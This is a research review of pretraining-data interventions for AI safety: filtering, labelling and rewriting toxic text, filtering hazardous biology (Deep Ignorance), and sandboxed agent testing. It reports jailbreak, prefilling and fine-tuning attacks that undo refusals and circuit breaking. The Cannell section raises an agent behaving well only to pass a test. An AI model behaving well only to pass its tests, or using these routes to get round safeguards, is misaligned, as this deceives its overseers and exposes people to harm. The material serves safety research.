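Models trained on old text can pick up its prejudices. Levine and colleagues write that talkie reflects the culture and values of its sources and can produce text that offends users. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about TypewriterLM.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues measured how much training it would take to change a model's values, so we learn little from either project about how hard such values are to correct. Historians may not want them corrected, since a model with its prejudices removed would misrepresent the period. Luo and colleagues plan to add guardrails to future releases. They also note that leaked modern values are harder to detect than leaked facts, because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

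Training only on old texts also doesn't guarantee that a model will match the style of a given period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark on representing the past, talkie beat GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given historical setting, but was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade. Its 19th-century prose tended to sound too modern, probably because more of its corpus comes from later decades. Recent reasoning models scored above 90% on knowledge of the past, far ahead of talkie.

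### Training AI systems that have never heard of computers

Some researchers have proposed withholding knowledge from AI for safety. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) suggests raising AI agents in simulated worlds that have magic instead of advanced technology. An agent with no concept of computation would have little reason to suspect that its world was a simulation. Developers could give it great power within that world and see whether it helped the other inhabitants or exploited them. An agent that knew it was being tested might behave well only to pass.

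The main doubt is whether a capable system could infer what its developers had withheld. Cannell argues that training data limits what any realistic agent can work out, and that even a genius raised in a village in 400 BCE would at best become another Plato. But Cannell concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer roughly what the outside world is like from one lifetime of observations. *Blog post review*, a response to Cannell's essay, adds that an ambitious agent might try to build planet-sized computers, and that the simulation's inability to support them could reveal that its world isn't real. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* raises a similar doubt about another proposal, because training a model to answer people's questions may already tell it enough to infer how they think.

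talkie's trouble with Python offers Cannell only slight support, because a weak model's failure to fill a gap says little about what a much stronger one could do. The leaks are a more immediate problem. Cannell expects language models to help write the simulated worlds, and Levine and colleagues found that modern models can slip modern facts into old text even when they are only transcribing it.

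## Toxic text: does removing it make a model easier or harder to align?

TypewriterLM and talkie picked up the prejudices of old text, but their developers didn't measure how hard those prejudices would be to correct. Other researchers have studied this question for modern toxic text. They trained some models with it and others without it, then tried to make both kinds polite.

Developers usually remove toxic text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering sexual and other harmful content from the pretraining data, followed by separate safety post-training. Filtering out abusive text gives a model less of it to imitate, but may also make the model worse at recognising it.

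### Less toxic output, worse recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found evidence for both effects. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, a cleaned web corpus, from which they had removed the more toxic documents. They identified these documents with Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and similar content. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text and, after fine-tuning on labelled examples, how well it identified such text.

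The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying toxicity. On every dataset, the model that identified toxicity best was trained with an inverse filter, which discards the least toxic documents. So a company that wants a model to moderate comments would do better to leave toxic text in the training data.

Filtering also reduced general ability somewhat. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61% of the text and lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this may be due to having less text. But a quality filter that kept only 46% raised the same average by 0.7%, so training on less text doesn't necessarily lower scores.

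Toxic text is often well written. Of the sources examined, books had the most profanity and sexual content, but they also scored highly for quality. Removing books from the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, reduced a model's toxic output by about 6% and its ability to identify toxicity by about 1%.

A model's abilities to write abuse and to recognise it may be easier to separate after pretraining. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the parameters a model uses to produce harmful responses left it able to detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. If so, a developer could keep toxic text in pretraining so that the model learns to recognise abuse, then suppress its ability to write it. However, fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored the harmful responses.

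Filters also make mistakes. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, cites a sentence that objectifies people by race. All four filters kept it, although two guardrail models, which screen text for safety, classified it as unsafe. Annotators also objected to removing some practical health information and political opinions.

### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

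In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tried conditional training, which keeps the toxic text but labels it. They split documents into sentences and used a classifier to estimate how toxic each one was. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a toxicity threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained a model on the labelled text in the usual way. To generate text, they started the model's output with the "good" marker.

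Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why labels help. Let $c$ be the text so far, $x$ the next token and $f$ the kind of text, here good or bad. An ordinary model isn't told $f$, so it has to infer it from the context:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c)$$

Suppose an insult has a 20% chance of coming next in bad text and a 0.1% chance in good text. If the context makes good and bad text equally likely, an ordinary model gives the insult a probability of about 10%. A user can raise that by writing something abusive, which makes bad text more likely. A model trained on text labeled good or bad can be given the "good" label, and the probability is then 0.1%.

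Korbak and colleagues tested this on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.0141 with standard training to 0.0011 with conditional training. They also tried dropping the documents with the worst average scores and repeating the rest to reach the same number of tokens. This filtering was the next best method for reducing toxicity, but it made models less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage, while conditional training made them slightly more accurate.

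In a similar experiment on personal information, such as phone numbers, conditional training worked better the earlier it started. The score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 when labelling was used throughout training, 0.0018 when it started halfway through, and 0.0023 when it started in the last tenth.

The reduction in toxicity is probably somewhat overstated, because Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training text and to score the output. Their models' replies also kept getting more toxic over ten rounds in which another model searched for prompts that would draw out toxic replies, although they stayed much less toxic than the standard model's.

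Castillo and colleagues have extended the method from two labels to 844. The labels for their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, come from features that a sparse autoencoder finds in another model. A separate part of the network processes the labels, and the text can't alter them, so a hostile prompt can't directly change the setting. They report that the model is easier to steer than comparable open models are with prompts or changes to activations, and that it withstands attacks that defeat those methods. A 400-million-parameter version also outperformed a matched model without the separate channel, so the result doesn't depend only on comparisons between differently trained models.

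Mancelle's training text, FineWeb-Edu, contains relatively little abuse. A model can learn from labels to avoid a kind of text only if the corpus includes it, so a developer who wanted a strong control for toxicity would presumably have to put some toxic text back.

### Why a rare concept is hard to steer

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues suggest that toxic text can help even without labels. Their argument starts from features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts. A model has more features than dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles and some have to overlap, which is called superposition.

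Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature $i$ as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a vector of length 1, so the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. An entanglement of 0 means the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as another feature. The formula uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones.

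Steering a model away from toxicity also affects any feature whose direction is entangled with toxicity. For example, if the directions for toxicity and informal speech have a cosine of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also pushes them 8 units away from informal speech. The model becomes more polite but worse at informal speech.

To see how entanglement depends on data, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences. Three random processes, each with four possible sequences, gave 12 features, and the models had only four dimensions to store them in. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

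$$\sqrt{\frac{N - M}{(N - 1)M}}$$

which is 0.43 here. The researchers then varied how much of the training data came from one of the three processes. When it was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As they added more of its data, the entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

By analogy, a model trained on text with almost no abuse may store toxicity in a direction that overlaps heavily with those of more common concepts. This is only an analogy, because nobody knows how many features a real language model has, and Li and colleagues didn't calculate entanglement for their larger models. They instead measured how well a simple linear classifier, called a probe, could detect toxicity from the activations.

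### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used the architecture of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every model on the same amount of clean text from C4 and varied the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total. Because the posts were added to the clean text rather than replacing some of it, models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion for the model with none.

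Probes detected toxicity better in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but probes were especially accurate on more of the model's attention heads, the small components that pass information between tokens. That is useful for steering, which changed only the 30 best of 384 heads. General ability hardly changed. With equal numbers of training tokens, MMLU scores ranged from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

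Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which has statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, which has sentence openings chosen because they drew toxic text from GPT-2. Perspective API rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text to check how much each method reduced general ability.

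| Method | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
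| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

With no intervention, the clean model was clearly less toxic than the 4chan model. This is the kind of measure on which phi-1.5 had done well. But the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two after every intervention, and weak steering cut its ToxiGen score to less than half the clean model's.

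The rows for stronger steering overstate the 4chan model's advantage, because steering also damaged it more. Strong steering raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, cutting the typical probability it gave to the correct next token by 46%, compared with 24% for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the clean model under strong steering, since their losses were similar (2.85 and 2.88). At these settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 compared with 19.8), but the two were about level on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 and 13.3).

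The result for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is more persuasive. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one, and developers use this kind of training much more widely than steering. After DPO, the two models had almost the same loss, and the 4chan model was much less toxic on both tests. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the 4chan model was only slightly less toxic than the clean one. This may be because good examples alone make less use of what a model has learned about bad ones than preference pairs and steering do.

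Labelling worked less well in Li and colleagues' experiment than in Korbak and colleagues'. They tested a similar method, which begins each text with a sentence stating whether it is toxic. It scored 19.0 on ToxiGen, a little worse than weak steering of the 4chan model, and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, barely better than the clean model with no intervention.

They also ran an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 requests, which could be chance, and the steering also impaired the 4chan model more.

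Adding more toxic data reduced toxicity only up to a point. Steered toxicity rose again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the data, although it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and had risen to 29.3 by 20%. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for their comparisons because it did best when steered on ToxiGen, so its scores on that test may be slightly too favorable. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment. The models were small and their training runs short, and a corpus hundreds of times larger might contain enough abuse to teach the concept even with a much smaller share of toxic text.

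The argument applies more to the language a model produces than to its knowledge. Rathi and Radford treat filtering data to shape a model's character and filtering it to limit dangerous capabilities as separate problems.

### Rewriting unsafe text

Developers can also rewrite toxic text to remove the abuse and keep the information. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, on the view that such posts contain some useful knowledge of the world.

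*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined rewriting with several other methods. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding explanations of why the material is sensitive. One page, a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

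They turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. They then turned those conversations into articles about ethics, which they call moral education. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at 5% of token positions in unsafe passages. The tag allows a method called SafeBeam, in which the model drafts several continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

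Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data to see what each step contributed. All the models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included training to refuse harmful requests. Almost none of them complied with such requests afterwards. Differences between the models appeared only after further fine-tuning on harmless school maths problems.

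| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than doing nothing. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' results, although a five-point difference between two training runs could be partly due to chance.

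The larger gains came from adding good examples, which is different from keeping bad ones. Refusals in the pretraining data closely resemble the behaviour being tested, so it isn't surprising that they helped. Maini and colleagues added refusals and moral education only to filtered text, so the results don't show whether filtering is useful once the good examples are in place.

The tags worked much better when they were in the pretraining data. When Maini and colleagues added them only during instruction tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the maths training, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining data. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when they are present from the start.

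### When to introduce unsafe topics

Sam, Goyal and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with different timings in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They introduced the rewrites, refusals and other safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never.

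With ordinary text generation, the model that saw only safe text was again the least safe base model. The earlier result is therefore less likely to be luck, but this isn't an independent replication, because all five researchers had also worked on *Safety Pretraining*. The safest base models were those that started getting the safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training. With SafeBeam, starting the safety data at the beginning of training was best.

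Filtering alone also seems to have reduced the model's factual knowledge. The model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of TriviaQA's factual questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the safety data from the start. The latter may have learned some of the extra facts from the rewritten pages, though the model that got the safety data after 60% of training did no better than the safe-only one.

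Sam and colleagues also used probes to measure how clearly each model separated safe from unsafe text in its activations. The separation was clearest in models trained on tagged data from the start, which is roughly what Li and colleagues' argument implies. But those models were the safest only when SafeBeam used the tags to choose between continuations. Models with a less clear separation were safer under ordinary generation. So a model can represent harm clearly without avoiding it, and the benefit of a clear representation may depend on a later method that uses it, such as steering or SafeBeam.

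### Unsafe answers from safe text

More recently, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) dispute how much protection filtering and rewriting provide. In *Beyond Safe Data*, they argue that a model can work out unsafe answers from safe text. They built an artificial world of drugs and outcomes in which a statement is harmful only if it starts from an injury and names a drug that causes it. A statement that a certain drug leads to heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects.

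Researchers removed every harmful statement from the training data and trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. After post-training, the model refused direct requests for ways to hurt someone. But when an attacker wrote the first word of its reply, it gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after fine-tuning on harmless data it did so 43.2% of the time. It could produce these answers because it had learned to reverse the safe statements. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings instead of removing them raised the rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly stopped the attacks from working, but it cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

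This is good evidence that filtering can miss facts a model can infer, but it is weaker evidence about toxicity. A model can deduce which drug causes an injury by reversing a sentence it has read, but it has no similar way to deduce a slur.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tested SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released. It refused nearly all direct requests, but attacks that manipulated its input often succeeded. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests, and with more than 60% even when using SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues had measured the effects of harmless fine-tuning, so these results show a limit of their method more than an error in their findings.

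Li, Tang and colleagues instead propose another form of labelling. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words and insert a label after each one, showing whether a classifier rated it safe. Korbak and colleagues' labels come before a sentence and guide what the model writes, while these come afterwards and train the model to judge what it has just written. The text ends after an "unsafe" label, so the model learns to stop there.

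They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and included similar verdicts in its post-training. The model identified 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for one that had the verdicts only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. This suggests that frequent training in judging text can help even when most of the text is safe.

The method works best when the developer controls how people fine-tune and run the model. In that setting, Li, Tang and colleagues mixed about 30 of their own training examples into the customer's data and made every reply begin with a safety verdict. Harmful requests then succeeded 0% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without those two measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip both measures, so the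 verdicts give an openly released model little protection against deliberate misuse.

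## Deep Ignorance: filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can screen users' prompts and the model's answers, and can cut off people who misuse it. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this and can't recall the copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune such a model to bypass its refusals or to make it better at causing harm.

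*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning had consistently taken no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added in post-training. A step is one update of the parameters on a small batch of text. The team therefore removed the dangerous material from the pretraining data. They came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

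### A word list and a classifier

Deep Ignorance used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because it could be discussed openly. WMDP-Bio is a test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on subjects close to biological weapons, such as the genetics of viruses. The answers are harmless in themselves, but the assumption is that a model that can't answer the questions also lacks dangerous knowledge. The test comes with 24,453 papers on these subjects, which served as the forget domain, and 66,360 on general biology, which were part of the retain domain.

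The first stage of the filter is a list of 6,178 technical terms. Llama 3.3 70B extracted terms from the forget papers and then checked that each was relevant to biological risk, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in general biology. Searching for the terms takes very little compute, and about 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further checking.

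On a test set that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents about hazardous subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about those subjects. A second stage can therefore review the flagged documents with ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. For example, the word list might flag a page that tells people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but the classifier should let it through. The experts had labelled only scientific papers, so the researchers used a Llama model to rewrite some of these as lectures, exams and articles to prepare the classifier for the variety of text on the web.

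O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. The classifier rejected a document if any passage had more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous, which removed 5% of the midtraining documents. A threshold of 50% would have removed 2%. Building the two-stage filter and running it on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much compute as training one model.

### What the filtered models knew

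Deep Ignorance then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from the DCLM corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and instructions. The token count was the same for every model, so those trained on filtered data repeated a small part of it.

The paper's "strong filter" removed every document that the word list flagged, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The "weak filter" was identical in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it also replaced the documents it removed with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to maintain the share of science.

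WMDP-Bio is an imperfect test of a model's biology knowledge, because a model can score well above chance without any. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answers, without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way. They also made a version that evaluates each of the four answers separately, as a continuation of the question, and selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

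| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when the test left out the answer options. When the options were included, they scored 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, so they kept at least half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage may come from shortcuts that the researchers didn't catch. But describing the filtered models as nearly at random chance is accurate only for the version without options.

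The filters hardly affected general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The difference is probably noise, because the unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison but 51.9% elsewhere in the paper.

Filtering might also have lowered the WMDP-Bio scores by removing multiple-choice questions, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 more such questions, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap seems to come from missing knowledge.

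### Resistance to adversarial fine-tuning

The more important test was whether an attacker could restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the forget papers. This favored the attacker, because WMDP-Bio's questions came from the same collection. Every model improved, but the filtered ones still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model.

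The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes a chosen subject, and earlier work had found it the most resistant to tampering. Before any fine-tuning, it worked about as well as filtering, doing slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the version without options. But a small amount of fine-tuning removed the protection, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no effect on the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering improved resistance by more than a factor of ten.

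The attack was small in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training and taking 17 hours on two GPUs. Deep Ignorance points out that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many thousands, so computing power isn't much of an obstacle. It suggests that finding good data might be. WMDP's papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to put together, and a collection of truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. The paper didn't test how much effort that would take or how well such a collection would work.

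EleutherAI's blog post about *Deep Ignorance* calls the result tamper resistance rather than tamper robustness, because enough good text would eventually teach a filtered model the subject. The progress talkie made in programming after 100,000 fine-tuning examples suggests the same. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who have little data of their own. A well-funded group with its own experts could probably overcome it.

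### When someone supplies the missing text

Filtering removed facts but left intact the models' general ability to understand a scientific passage. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers, and asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them.

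This matters because many models can now search the web. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that a person who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model would add little. That argument is weaker for AI agents that can find many documents, combine them and help someone apply them. Filtering the training data does not prevent this unless the search tool also excludes the material.

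Adding circuit breaking to filtered models mostly stopped them from answering the questions, even when the abstract was in the prompt. The combination was also more resistant than filtering alone to prompts containing sample questions and answers, and to direct manipulation of the model's activations. But none of the models withstood being fine-tuned and then asked the questions with the abstract supplied. Fine-tuning presumably removed the circuit breaking, so the model could find the answer in the abstract. For an open-weight model, the combination therefore protects mainly against people who don't fine-tune it.

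Another attempt to strengthen the filter failed. The researchers had Claude rewrite the forget papers with false information and added the results to midtraining, hoping that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to teach. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice questions, but on other measures they often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling advanced biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. They also think the papers didn't give the model coherent false beliefs because each was rewritten separately, without keeping the false claims consistent across papers.

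### Why biology differs from toxicity

These results seem to conflict with the research on toxic text, where filtering alone sometimes made models harder to keep polite or safe. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model trained without them doesn't learn it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request needs no precise information, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost anywhere in its training data.

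They tested this idea on two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of compliance. This fits the explanation, but the two models have only 1.7 billion parameters each, and the researchers warn against assuming large models would behave the same way.

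The biology filter targets only knowledge, so there is no reason to expect it to make a model less willing to help with a weapon. None of the models had been trained as an assistant, so the study doesn't show whether a model that lacks the knowledge is easier to teach to refuse.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and compared six ways of finding it, from a list of names to a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document.

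The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on Claude's answers to harmful and harmless questions. The prompted Claude model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole corpus.

The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data. Adding the prompted Claude as a second check on the small classifier's decisions slightly raised the resulting model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ from the synthetic ones they had used to choose a classifier. A filter's accuracy on a test set is therefore only a rough guide to what a model will learn after filtering, and the only sure way to find out is to train the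 model.

When Chen and colleagues filtered with the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed between 42% and 46% of that advantage in their models on the full WMDP-Bio test. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the models, corpora and questions were different, and Chen and colleagues don't give the size of their model or the share of text they removed.

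They found no significant loss on general knowledge, code, prose, or ordinary chemistry and biology at this setting. But their model started only 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The study supports the finding that a filter can lower hazardous knowledge without much damage elsewhere. It provides no evidence on resistance to attack, because they didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

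### What developers disclose

Several companies have reported filtering dangerous material from pretraining, mostly in a sentence or two. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists CBRN among the subjects that OpenAI's classifiers screen for. The gpt-oss models reused those filters, and their model card says the filtering focused particularly on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. None of these documents states how much text the filters removed or how the models would have performed without them.

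Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies "could absolutely do this [filter pretraining data], and who knows if they do it". Biderman said companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and copyright risk.

The one result OpenAI has published is discouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability. They had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so they expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology. After similar post-training, the two models performed about equally well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

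This is weak evidence against Deep Ignorance's method. The two models may differ in many other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. Halving the text on a subject is also very different from removing nearly all of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned a good deal even from a tenth as many exposures, so a model that sees half as many mentions of a common fact should still learn it. The result does suggest that a large corpus covers biology many times over, so a filter has to be thorough to have much effect.

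More recent open-weight models don't necessarily have such a filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, November 2026) describes a model with 501 billion parameters. Its training data was filtered for sexual content, duplicates and personal data, but the report mentions no filter for biology and leaves detection of "individual harms" to future training. Beam scored 48.5% on a test of routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. A score of 33% on that test is above the median for expert biologists.

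Reflection nevertheless rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as limited, because it compares the model with other open-weight models. Seven of the 12 others it tested scored higher on the laboratory test. By this standard, a developer gains little by filtering if others don't, since an attacker could download a different model. Every developer could use the same reasoning to justify not filtering, even if the public would be safer if they all filtered.

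### The cost to legitimate biology

A filter can't easily separate dangerous biology from useful biology, because the two share much of their content. The word list in Deep Ignorance includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and the name of an HIV drug. The filter flags a document only if it contains at least two listed terms, but many articles on vaccines or immunology would. The strong filter has no second stage, so it would remove all of those articles from the training data.

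The general tests would show only part of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues measured school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of that measure because these overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable for detecting unintended damage, but it means they counted a loss of virology knowledge as success, though a doctor or vaccine researcher might miss it. The tests are also multiple-choice, so they can't show whether a filtered model would be worse at helping with a real research project.

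Chen and colleagues found that ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when they made their filter more aggressive. A developer might accept that loss in a small general-purpose model, but it matters much more in a leading model that scientists use in their work.

Developers may also need to filter more broadly for larger models. A larger model might learn enough general biology to infer some of what the filter removed, as Li, Tang and colleagues' models did by reversing safe statements about drugs. Preventing this could require removing the general biology as well. The experiments in Deep Ignorance can't show how serious the problem is, because the models had only 6.9 billion parameters and, even without a filter, did worse on this material than other open models of similar size. The unfiltered model scored 43.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6% on the same questions.

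Companies that keep their weights private can reduce the drawbacks of filtering. Since a filtered model can still use text in its prompt, the company could give approved biologists access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else. That wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control what users put in the prompt.

A more precise filter would help with either kind of model. EleutherAI expects better classifiers to achieve the same effect while removing far less text. Rathi and Radford go further by filtering individual tokens, which can remove the hazardous passages from a document and leave the rest.

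## Filtering single tokens: removing medical knowledge and training refusals

The filters in Deep Ignorance kept or dropped whole documents, but a mostly harmless page can contain a sentence or two about a hazardous subject. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 picked up some French from short passages inside English documents. In early 2026 they tested a filter that removes individual tokens.

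They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to minimise a model's medical knowledge while preserving its knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, physiology, virology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or childcare. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 tokens per parameter.

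By the classifier's count, 77% of the documents in this corpus contain at least one medical token, but only 37% are more than a tenth medical. A document filter marked 18% of the documents as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave many medical fragments in the remaining documents.

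### Masking tokens and removing them

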